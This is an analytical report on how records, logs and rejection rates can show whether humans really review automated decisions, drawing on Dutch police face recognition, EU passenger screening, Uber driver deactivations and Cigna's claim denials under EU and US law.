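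If the expert recognises nobody, a second expert repeats the search without using the first one's findings. If the expert sees a possible match, two other experts compare the two faces in detail, and the one who found it takes no further part. According to the entry *CATCH (Central Automatic TeChnology for Recognition of Persons)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the experts do not know which case they are working on or who else is working on it, and cannot see each other's results.

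Each of the two fills in a form on which they grade facial features as similar, different, different for a reason that can be explained, strongly distinctive or not visible. They briefly explain their findings, choose one of five conclusions and give reasons for their choice. The conclusions range from many indications that the faces belong to different people to many indications that they belong to the same person, and include options for an undecided result and for images that are too poor.

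If their conclusions are close, the police generally record the more cautious one. For example, if one expert finds indications of a match and the other finds many indications, the police record only "indications". If the conclusions are further apart, a manager checks whether someone broke the procedure. If someone did, two new experts start again; otherwise, the manager records the most cautious conclusion.

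The police store all of these forms, which would be much better evidence than two clicks. Reasons that mention the shape of a nostril are evidence that an expert examined the faces, and two separate forms are evidence that each expert reached their own view. The forms would also show any disagreement between the experts, whereas the report that goes to detectives contains only their joint conclusion. But people write these forms, so the AI Act's duty to keep automatic logs may not cover them.

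The separation is not perfect. The two experts who make the detailed comparison presumably know that a pair reaches them only after somebody has suspected a match. That knowledge could influence them as Howard's "same person" label did, though more weakly. Both sources also describe how the procedure should work but don't test how closely the experts follow it.

Other organisations arrange the check differently. Three experts at the Netherlands Forensic Institute always review facial images independently because they accept that they have biases, according to *Computer assists NFI experts in comparing faces in photographs* (2022). In Britain, the Home Office requires both a trained user and the investigating officer to look at each possible match from the Police National Database. The officer may notice things the trained user cannot, but may also want the match to be right.

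### Detroit after the arrest of Robert Williams

In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches, after face-recognition software had wrongly picked out his driving licence photo. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) calls the arrest one of the clearest known examples of the dangers of police misusing the technology. The city later paid him $300,000 (Ed White, Associated Press, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024).

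His lawsuit alleged that a detective had left information out of the arrest warrant application and so misled the judge who issued the warrant. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, evidence from the case also showed that the city had no policy on police use of face recognition at the time. There was therefore no procedure to compare the records of his case against.

The settlement changed this. Its rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), and the court can enforce them for four years. An examiner who finds a possible suspect must now have at least one other examiner and a supervisor corroborate the lead, and all three must sign off on it. Their names go on a lead report, which police must attach to any request for a warrant against that person. A judge can therefore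 see who checked the match, and the report will probably remain in the court file after the department has deleted its logs.

The report must also include the original image and any edited version, and list anything that makes the image less reliable, such as poor light. It must give the number of other photos of the same person in the database. If the database held five other photos of a suspect and the software had not ranked them highly, his lawyer could ask why.

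The form is weaker evidence that the examiners judged independently. Three people signed off, but it has only one field for the date and time when the report was final, and it has no space for the second examiner's reasons. The rule that the first examiner must "corroborate" a lead also suggests that the second knows what the first found. The form helps show that three named people responded, but a CATCH form is better evidence of what each of them thought.

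The department's audit log contains even less about the check. It must include the user's name and unit, the date, the case number and the justification for the search, but it doesn't have to include the second examiner or the result. Police must keep the log for at least a year.

Detroit's rules also bar police from arresting someone based only on a face-recognition lead and a witness who picks that person out of a lineup. The software selects people who look like the culprit, so the witness may pick an innocent person because of the same resemblance. The last row of the table above shows the same kind of shared mistake, but with a second reviewer instead of a witness. Before an arrest, two senior officers must approve the other evidence in writing.

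The settlement also required an audit of earlier arrests and warrants that followed a face-recognition lead. Auditors could find the cases in a log of search requests that the police had kept since February 2017, but they had to examine each investigation to learn whether independent evidence supported the arrest. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, so a police force could have deleted most of such a log long before anyone ordered the audit. The settlement requires the police to tell the prosecutor about unsupported arrests, but its audit clause does not require them to publish the results.

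Records can also reveal checks that did not happen. According to *CaraComp's Biometrics (2026)*, New York police ran about 26,000 searches and skipped a supervisor's check in a third of them. This figure comes from a face-recognition vendor's blog post, which is not a strong source. Even if it is correct, a missing entry could mean that a supervisor looked at the match but did not record the check.

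Another New York case shows a limit of comparing faces alone. *The Chief's NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the arrest of Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a face search. He says he is 6 feet 2 inches tall, while the man police were looking for was 5 feet 6. Experts who saw only the two faces, as in CATCH, could not have noticed the height difference. Hiding the rest of the file from them protects their judgement, but somebody else then has to compare the match with it.

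### How many matches reviewers reject

Reviewers who never reject a match might not really be checking. The Dutch police publish yearly figures that seem to help test for this. The figures below cover images from Dutch investigations that were good enough to search. They come from *Politie's CATCH jaarcijfers 2021*, *Politie's Centrale Automatische TeChnologie voor Herkenning (CATCH) Jaarcijfers 2023* and, for 2024, the trade magazine Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*.

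| Year | Images searched | Person recognised | Nobody recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 843 | 112 | 731 | 13% |
| 2021 | 913 | 104 | 809 | 11% |
| 2022 | 631 | 130 | 501 | 21% |
| 2023 | 1,033 | 424 | 609 | 41% |
| 2024 | 884 | 499 | 385 | 56% |

The 385 unsuccessful searches in 2024 are not a count of matches that experts rejected. CATCH returns a list of similar faces even if the person is not in the database, so experts reject faces in successful searches too. A search can fail because the police have no photo of the person, because the software did not list him, because the experts overlooked him, or because the first expert saw a possible match and the later ones were not convinced. Only a separate count of these last cases would show how often the final check stops a match, and the yearly figures do not include one.

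The rising share of recognitions is also hard to interpret. Security Management attributes the rise to a new algorithm that the police introduced at the end of 2023, but the share had already doubled that year. The database also shrank, from photos of about 1.62 million people in December 2022, according to *Politie's CATCH jaarcijfers 2022 (2023)*, to about 869,000 a year later. In 2024, experts accepted 44% of the images that detectives submitted, down from 61% in 2023, so the images they searched may have been clearer.

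The experts may also have become more inclined to see a match, known in signal detection theory as a lower criterion. A lower criterion and better sensitivity would both produce more recognitions, but only better sensitivity would be an improvement. To tell the two apart, the police would need to know how many recognitions were correct.

The stored forms could show how often the two later experts declined to confirm a possible match, which would be a more useful statistic. But a rate close to zero could mean either that the first expert was very accurate or that the later ones were deferring. Mixing in test pairs, as suggested above for RBI reviewers, would help to show which.

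## Air passenger screening, where each human review must be documented

The EU's system for screening air passengers has produced rough figures on how often human reviewers reject a possible match, which Dutch police don't publish for face matches. Its rules also require people to review every match before anyone acts on it. The AI Act requires this only for remote biometric identification.

The system's legal basis is *Directive (EU) 2016/681* (European Parliament and Council, 2016), known as the PNR Directive. A passenger name record (PNR) is an airline's booking record, which can include names, travel dates, itinerary, contact details, and payment and baggage information.

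### How the screening works

Each participating country has a passenger information unit, which is part of the police or another authority that fights serious crime. For flights into and out of the EU, airlines send it the records 24 to 48 hours before departure and again once boarding has closed. Countries can also include flights within the EU. The unit may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime.

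The unit's software can compare passengers with databases, such as lists of people the police want to arrest. It can also apply pre-determined criteria, which describe suspicious travel patterns. In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) gives the example of a passenger who takes a route common among drug traffickers, books at the last moment and pays in cash.

Both methods flag innocent people. Suppose the police want to arrest a woman called Maria Silva, and a different Maria Silva books a flight from Toronto to Lisbon. Airlines don't have to check that booking data are accurate or complete, and some bookings contain little more than a name and the flight details. Without a date of birth, the software can't tell the two women apart.

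Article 6(5) therefore requires that any positive match be "individually reviewed by non-automated means" to verify whether the police or another competent authority needs to act. The unit may send a flagged passenger's data to those authorities only after this review, and only case by case. If the unit follows the rule, border police in Lisbon will hear about Silva only after a person has decided to tell them, so the transfer is evidence that somebody responded to the match.

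### What Article 13 requires the unit to record

Article 13(5) requires the unit to document its systems and procedures, including the names of the staff who process passenger data and their levels of access. This helps to show that the unit assigned someone to the task. Article 13(6) requires the unit to record at least the collection, consultation, disclosure and erasure of data. For each consultation and disclosure, the record must show the purpose, date and time and, as far as possible, who did it and who received the data. The unit must keep these records for five years and give them to the national data protection authority on request.

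Review appears only indirectly in the logs because it is not one of the four operations. When an officer opens Silva's booking, the system should record a consultation. If he confirms the match and alerts the border police, it should also record a disclosure. If he rejects the match, the system may record only the consultation, just as it would if he opened the booking but never assessed the match. Article 12(5) allows but does not require the unit to store the rejected result so that the same passenger doesn't trigger another false match.

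Some countries did not copy even these duties correctly into national law. The European Commission found that every country required its unit to keep records, but three had not properly adopted the rules on what the records must contain. Three others had widened the purposes for which the unit could use the records. Five had omitted the retention period or got it wrong.

### What the EU Court requires of a review

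The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. In June 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the PNR Directive but interpreted it narrowly (Case C-817/19). Because the software produces so many false positives, the Court held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check.

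The judgment describes this check in more detail than Article 14 of the AI Act describes oversight. The unit must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria for verifying whether, and to what extent, the match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing was free of discrimination. The unit must not pass on the result if reviewers find nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or if there is reason to think the result is discriminatory.

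National rules must also guide the reviewers well enough to ensure uniform practice within the unit. A supervisor could test this by giving the same 50 old matches to several officers and comparing their decisions. If one officer confirmed 40 and another confirmed five, the unit's practice would not be uniform, even if its logs were complete.

When the human and automated results differ, the authorities must, where applicable, prefer the human one. This supports the claim that, at least in law, the reviewer can change the result.

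The Court also filled much of the gap in Article 13 by reading it together with recital 37 of the directive. It held that units must document all processing in the advance assessment of passengers, including the individual review, so that they can monitor themselves and the lawfulness of the processing can be verified.

The judgment doesn't list the fields this documentation needs, but its purpose implies some. The entry "Reviewed by officer 14, rejected" would fail Janssen's test, because the officer could have left the same entry after ignoring the review criteria. A reason such as "date of birth differs from the alert by 11 years" would be much better evidence that the officer had examined the booking, and a supervisor could check whether it was true.

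These reasons may not be kept for long. The directive lets a unit store a rejected result only while it still holds the passenger's data. The Court ruled that countries may not keep every passenger's data for five years, and that to keep data longer than six months they need objective evidence of a link to terrorism or serious crime. Three years after Silva's flight, the access log could still show that an officer had opened her booking, but the result of his review might have been deleted.

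The Court also held that the words "pre-determined criteria" rule out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weightings without human intervention or review. It might be impossible to understand why such a system had flagged a passenger, which could make the human review redundant. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights* describes similar reasoning by the Advocate General, the Court's independent adviser. The AI Act does not generally ban such systems. An overseer might therefore have to review a score without being able to find out what produced it, and logging her review would not change that.

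### Were five out of six matches wrong?

In paragraph 106, which contains the judgment's best-known figure, the Court of Justice of the EU wrote that individual review in 2018 and 2019 found the matches to be incorrect for "at least five out of six individuals identified". The Court took this figure from the Commission's review, which gives the following percentages of all passengers whose data the units had collected.

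| Year | Flagged by the software | Passed on after review | Share of flagged passengers not passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 84% |
| 2019 | 0.59% | 0.11% | 81% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Five out of six is 83%, so the published figures support the Court's statement for 2018 but fall slightly short for 2019, by more than rounding can explain. "About four out of five" would be safer for both years.

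The word "incorrect" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because the Commission counted passengers whose data went to the authorities after a review, and reviewers drop matches for several reasons. Silva may be the wrong person, she may be the right person but wanted for a minor offence outside the directive's scope, or the reviewer may be unable to tell. One country reported having to discard a large majority of its matches because confirming them by hand was too cumbersome and, without more data, ultimately impossible.

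EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* restates the figure as five out of six people being falsely identified. This fairly summarises the Court's wording, but the underlying figures show only that the units didn't pass on most matches. The European Commission warns that countries did not compile their statistics in a standard way.

But even accurate software can produce a high share of wrong matches when very few passengers are wanted, because its small error rate applies to everyone else. Suppose 100 of 100,000 passengers are on a wanted list. The software flags all 100 and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, which is about 500 people. About five out of six flagged passengers are then wrong matches.

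### What a high rejection rate can show

A unit could list its reviewers' names even if nobody there ever disagreed with the software, whereas a rejection rate of 80% shows that reviewers do disagree with it. To see what else a rejection rate can and cannot rule out, suppose that three units each receive 1,000 matches, of which 180 are correct, and that all three record the same number of reviewers' names.

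| What the reviewers do | Rejected | Correct matches passed on | Wrong matches passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every match and make no mistakes | 820 | 180 | 0 |
| Confirm everything | 0 | 180 | 820 |
| Pass on 180 without looking and discard the rest for lack of time | 820 | About 32 | About 148 |

A supervisor can use the rejection rate, but not the names, to tell the unit that confirms everything from the careful one. The careful unit and the overworked one have the same rate, so to tell them apart, the supervisor would need to know the reasons for the rejections or how many of the passengers who were passed on were the right people.

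The border police often learn this when they check a passenger's passport. But according to the European Commission, border police and other authorities in some countries gave the units little feedback, citing confidentiality, data protection and open investigations. Feedback would also reveal only one kind of mistake, because if a reviewer wrongly rejects a match, the wanted passenger walks through the airport and nobody reports the error.

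German figures show how much a rate depends on what the unit counts. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports an Interior Ministry reply to a parliamentary question. In 2019, software at the Federal Criminal Police Office produced 111,588 "technical hits", of which 1,960 remained after checking. In 2020, 5,347 of 78,179 remained. The unit dropped 98% of its hits in 2019 and 93% in 2020.

These rates are not directly comparable with the EU average. The staff also removed duplicates, so one passenger may account for several hits. The checking included a "complex search procedure", and if software did part of it, some of the rejections are not evidence of human review.

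In 2020, officers met 3,593 passengers at airports after the German unit confirmed their hits. They sought 460 of them for arrest, but 2,352 only to establish where they lived. The Court later required a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and the figures don't show how many of the 2,352 would have met that test. Reviewers can reject thousands of mistaken identities and still pass on people whom the directive doesn't cover.

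A low rejection rate does not prove poor review either. If airlines supplied every passenger's date of birth, the software would not flag the wrong Maria Silva, so careful reviewers would have fewer matches to reject. The rate also excludes people the software missed, because they never reach a reviewer. And it covers the whole unit, so if the police stop Silva, an 80% rejection rate is only weak evidence that anyone looked carefully at her match.

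Countries don't have to publish or report a rejection rate. Article 20 requires them to send the Commission the number of passengers whose data they collected and exchanged and the number they identified for further examination, but not the number the software flagged and a reviewer cleared. Comparing figures also requires checking the terms, because the Court calls the software's result a "hit" and the reviewed result a "match", while the Commission's review reverses the two terms in its statistics.

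### The PNR duties and Article 12 compared

The two laws do not necessarily apply to the same software. A program that only compares names with a list or follows rules that people wrote may not count as AI under the AI Act. The comparison is still useful because both laws require records of automated systems that can affect people's rights.

| Item | PNR Directive, as the Court interprets it | AI Act |
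|---|---|---|
| Review of each result | Every positive match | No general duty; two people for biometric matches, with exceptions (Article 14(5)) |
| Operations to record | Collection, consultation, disclosure, erasure and the individual review | Events relevant to risks, the provider's monitoring and the deployer's monitoring (Article 12(2)) |
| People involved | Whoever consulted or disclosed the data, as far as possible | Only for biometric identification (Article 12(3)) |
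| Time | Date and time of each consultation and disclosure | Only for biometric identification: start and end of each use |
| Outcome of the review | Not listed, but probably necessary to verify lawfulness | Not listed |
| Form | Log or other documentation | Automatic log |
| Minimum retention | Five years for the records of operations | Six months (Articles 19 and 26(6)) |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that the PNR Directive requires a review of every match. A missing record is therefore a reason to suspect a breach, which it usually isn't under the AI Act.

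An officer's typed explanation can count as documentation under the PNR rules, but the AI Act's duty to keep automatic logs may not cover a recruiter's written reasons.

The PNR rules also place the duties on one organisation, the passenger information unit, which employs the reviewers, applies the criteria and keeps the records. It cannot blame a missing review record on a software provider as easily as an employer could.

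Even so, the PNR records don't prove all six claims about oversight. The staff list, access levels, consultation record and decision can together support the claims that an officer was assigned, could change the result, was shown it and responded to it. A specific reason for the decision supports the claim that the officer examined the result. Independent judgement can only be inferred, because the officer knows the software has flagged the passenger.

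### What has happened since the judgment

Not all countries adapted quickly to the judgment. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reports that in November 2022, members of the European Parliament worried that some governments were trying to circumvent it. In October 2023, the Belgian Constitutional Court annulled parts of the country's law.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued a first statement on the judgment in December 2022. In March 2025, it issued *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive*, which gave the units further guidance on how to adapt and limit their processing (EDPB, 2025). The statement's version history lists one later change, an editorial correction to a footnote in July 2026.

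The exchange of passenger data has expanded, with new rules covering Iceland and Switzerland taking effect on 1 December 2026, according to *New EU passenger data rules for Iceland and Switzerland* (Nandkeolyar, 2026). But the directive required only one Commission review, due in May 2020, and the Commission has apparently not published comparable EU-wide figures since. The available rejection rates therefore predate the Court's requirements and cannot be used to judge whether reviews have improved.

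Passengers may also never learn that someone reviewed their match. The Court held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. Scholars writing for Verfassungsblog (2023) argue that this seems to require authorities to notify people whose matches a reviewer has confirmed. At that time, neither the directive nor most national laws expressly required such notice. If the police only watched Silva discreetly after her flight, she would have no reason to ask who confirmed her match or why.

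## Uber's account deactivations and the burden of proving human review in court

Passenger information units must document each human review because the EU Court read that duty into the PNR Directive. Most organisations have no such duty, but they may still have to convince a court that a person made a decision. Uber had to do this in Amsterdam after four drivers argued that software had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that two employees had reviewed each case, but in April 2023 it lost against three of the four drivers because it couldn't show that the employees' part in the decisions was more than a formality.

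### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

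European data protection authorities require human involvement in a decision to be meaningful, because a company could otherwise easily avoid Article 22 by paying somebody to confirm whatever the software suggested. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš's (2023) commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, summarises the authorities' guidelines. Under these guidelines, the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the involvement must not be merely symbolic. Organisations should also record how far people take part in a decision process and at what stage, but such a record describes the general procedure, not what happened in an individual driver's case.

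Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system that people can oversee effectively, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what somebody did about a particular decision. A company could buy software that fully complies with Article 14 and still breach Article 22 because its staff never used the override button.

In its December 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank clerk's signature on the refusal therefore doesn't necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

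PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance under which reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when there is reason to. It also reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. That proposal is separate from the 2026 amendment of the AI Act.

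### What Uber said its employees did

When the case began, an Uber spokesperson said the company had deactivated the drivers "only" after manual reviews by a specialist team, according to HRreview's *Uber taken to court after firing drivers using automated algorithms*.

In court, Uber gave a fuller account, which the law firm BDK Advokati describes in *Uber judgment*. Uber said that software called ERAF first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. According to Uber, internal protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud.

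According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the two employees also had to agree. On paper, this resembles the two-person check that the AI Act requires for remote biometric identification, with the advantage that under the protocols the employees had to look for other evidence.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in March 2021 and ruled that meaningful human involvement had taken place. According to Pitane Blue, the drivers' unions objected that the judgment placed too much of the burden of proof on workers. They had a point, because a driver in London could hardly find out what two risk team employees had done in Kraków.

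### What the appeal court found missing

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the finding for drivers 1, 2 and 4. It held that Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced the decisions. It also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples of, or figures on, cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to close the account. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) quotes a translation of the ruling that describes the reviews as not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

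Driver 3 lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute it. The court found that this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

Uber didn't need a log to prove that the interview took place, because the driver had been there and could have contradicted Uber. None of the drivers could contradict a claim about what employees in Kraków had read on their screens. An interview can also give a reviewer information that the software lacks, such as a road closure that explains a long detour. But an employee who had already made up his mind could still hold an interview, so "sufficiently plausible" is a much lower standard than proof of independent judgement.

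The court ordered Uber to give the three successful drivers meaningful information about the automated decisions. According to Metikoš, paragraph 3.28 of the judgment requires Uber to disclose the factors it considered and their weights "at an aggregate level". Uber had argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court replied that these concerns could not justify withholding everything, since Uber could provide part of the information.

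Driver 3 had no right to this information because the court limited the right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading, partly because people can also need an explanation when an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role in a human decision. The Austrian data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020.

Under the Amsterdam court's reading of the GDPR, a company that proves meaningful human involvement avoids both the restriction on automated decisions and the duty to explain them. It therefore has a strong reason to keep records that make its reviews look thorough. The AI Act partly makes up for the missing explanation. For most Annex III systems, Article 86 gives people affected by a decision that relies on the system a right to an explanation of its role, even if a person made the final decision.

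### The penalties and the 2026 fine

On 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the earlier court order for two drivers. By then Uber owed €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 accruing each day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from ADCU, the union that supported the drivers.

The union says Uber supplied more information about the human review but none about the automated part of the decisions, and again argued that the decisions were not automated. The judge rejected that argument because the appeal court had already decided the point. Evidence of review may therefore be useless if a company produces it only after losing.

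A separate investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and ended in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The decision covers 2018 to 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. It refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these deactivations.

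Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because low ratings had led it to deactivate only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a statement in which Uber said it had discontinued the policies years ago. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* appeared in October 2026.

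Another case concerns decisions that employees could hardly review one by one. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, Stichting WIE International's summary of its claim against Uber, alleges that software chooses which driver gets each trip and sets the driver's pay for it, without human intervention. The claim covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020.

### Would a log have helped Uber?

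The table compares Uber's explanation in the 2023 case with what a detailed log could have added if it had recorded the employees' actions. Article 12(2) of the AI Act does not clearly require logs to record those actions.

| Claim | Uber's explanation | What a detailed log could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Uber assigned people to review the cases | A specialist risk team did this work | Little; staff records would be better evidence |
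| They were able to change the result | They could rule out fraud | Each employee's permissions, and past cases in which they had cleared a driver |
| The software showed them its output | They acted on its fraud signals | The time at which each employee opened the case |
| They responded to it | Two employees had to agree | Two user IDs, with the time of each decision |
| They examined the material behind it | Protocols told them to analyse other facts | Which trip records they opened, and for how long |
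| They reached independent judgements | Each decision followed an investigation | Very little without written reasons |

The court mostly objected to the last two claims. It wanted to know what the employees had contributed, which it could not have learned from two confirmations in a log.

A log might have helped Uber more by supplying the missing figures. If it had shown that the risk team cleared 300 of 1,000 flagged drivers after speaking to them, the court would have had some reason to believe that the team could and did disagree with the software. That would still have been indirect evidence about drivers 1, 2 and 4. A short note in each driver's file explaining which trips the employee had checked and why an innocent explanation did not fit would have been better evidence.

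The court also cared whether the driver had a chance to respond, which none of the six claims states directly. A recruiter can examine a CV without speaking to the applicant, but a reviewer deciding whether a driver took a detour on purpose may miss the most important evidence by never asking him. A log could record the time of a call, but not whether the reviewer took the driver's answer seriously.

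A log could also have supported the drivers' case. If it showed a fraud signal at 02:13:09, a blocked account at 02:13:10 and no employee opening the file until 10:40, those times would be strong evidence that software alone had imposed the suspension, even if two employees carefully reviewed the permanent closure later. This matters because the Dutch authority's fine also covers temporary suspensions.

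The AI Act might not have required a log here. Annex III covers systems that help decide whether to end a work-related contract, and this could apply to Uber's deactivations. But ERAF may not count as an AI system if it only applied rules that people had written. Article 22 of the GDPR applies either way, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

### Who has to prove that a review took place

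In Dutch civil cases, whoever asserts a fact normally has to prove it. But Articles 5(2) and 24 of the GDPR require the organisation responsible for personal data to demonstrate that it complies with the law. Zwenne (2024), in slides on collective privacy claims, presents these rules together and asks whether the GDPR reverses the burden of proof.

In Case C-340/21, about a hack of the Bulgarian tax authority, the EU Court of Justice held that an organisation sued for damages must prove that its security measures were appropriate. The same reasoning seems to apply to human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, though the case did not concern that article. Claimants must still prove that they suffered damage.

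The two Uber rulings show that the outcome can depend on how much explanation a court demands. Uber gave both courts much the same account of its risk team. The District Court accepted this account, while the Court of Appeal expected details that only Uber could provide. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, a company with no records of its reviews is at a serious disadvantage, because it will struggle to supply those details years later.

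#### The revised Product Liability Directive

A person harmed by a faulty AI system may also be able to sue its manufacturer. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. The claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

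Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the log consisted of unexplained codes.

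Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation where the law requires them. That could cover a high-risk AI system with no event log, but probably not a hiring system whose log omits only the recruiter's name, which Article 12 does not expressly require.

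A further presumption applies to claimants who, even after disclosure, face excessive difficulties because of technical or scientific complexity. They still have to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive would do little for Uber's drivers. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Neither lost income nor discrimination is enough on its own. The directive also places liability on manufacturers, importers and others who supply products, so an employer that merely uses a hiring system is not liable.

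Even where the directive applies, the human review may not matter much to the injured person. Suppose software marks a cancer patient's scan as normal, and a radiologist clicks "Agree" without looking at the scan. If the software was defective, its manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist. The log of the click would matter more afterwards, if the manufacturer tried to recover part of the money from the hospital.

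#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered more of these cases. It was meant for claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use high-risk AI. It could have helped someone who had lost income, if national law allowed compensation for that, because it was not limited to injury and property damage.

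Under Article 3 of the proposal, a court could have ordered a provider or user to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system. If the defendant disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, an employer that refused to hand over its oversight records might have had to prove that it had overseen the system properly.

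However, the proposal's preamble excluded harm that followed from a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice. An employer could therefore have argued that its recruiter had assessed each applicant, and the parties would again have disputed whether she really had. Metikoš also objected that the disclosure rules would help people only after they had suffered harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

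#### When the dispute starts after six months

Disputes often last much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Uber had closed the four drivers' accounts before the first judgment in March 2021, and the appeal ruling came more than two years later. The Dutch fine of 2026 concerned events going back to 2018. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant generally has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

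Suppose the company rejects the applicant behind CV-3187 in March 2028 and deletes its logs in October. In January 2029, she learns that software had scored her application. If six months was an appropriate retention period for that system's logs, the deletion did not breach the AI Act.

In a claim under Article 22, the missing log would probably hurt the employer more than the applicant. The applicant would first need some reason to believe that the decision was automated, such as a rejection email that arrived one second after she applied. The employer would then have to explain how a person had been involved, even if it had kept the log for the AI Act's minimum period. The recruiter might testify but is unlikely to remember one of several hundred CVs.

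Under the Product Liability Directive, lawful deletion could hurt the claimant instead. A manufacturer can disclose only evidence that it still has, so a court might not presume a defect just because an old log is gone. The claimant could try to rely on the presumption for people who face excessive difficulties in proving their case, but she would need other evidence that a defect was likely. A court would have much better grounds for suspicion if the manufacturer had deleted the log after learning of the claim.

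The GDPR lets organisations keep personal data beyond six months for as long as they need it to bring or defend legal claims, though they have to justify the period. An employer could delete detailed click records early and keep the recruiter's decision and reasons until the time limit for claims has passed. An applicant who suspects that nobody read her CV should ask for her data within the first six months, while the employer is still likely to have the log.

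## Review times and override rates as evidence

Uber gave the Amsterdam appeal court no figures on how often its risk team cleared drivers the software had flagged. An organisation that keeps such figures, or records how long each review took, can use them to defend itself, but its opponents can use them too. Review times are especially one-sided, because a very short time is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read the file, but a long time is much weaker evidence that she did. She can't have read it on screen for longer than it was open, but it may have been open while she was doing something else.

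### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

The best-known example is Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on the company's internal records. According to the records, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the combination is on Cigna's list of accepted pairs, Cigna pays the claim. If not, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that the medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of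 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said.

Ten seconds for 50 claims is 0.2 seconds each, a sixth of the reported average of 1.2 seconds. Both figures could be right if the doctors paused between batches or took longer over some claims. The average limits how many claims they could have examined properly, though it doesn't show how they divided their time. If examining a claim properly takes at least 30 seconds, the doctors could have done so for at most 4% of the claims (1.2 ÷ 30), even if they spent no time on the rest.

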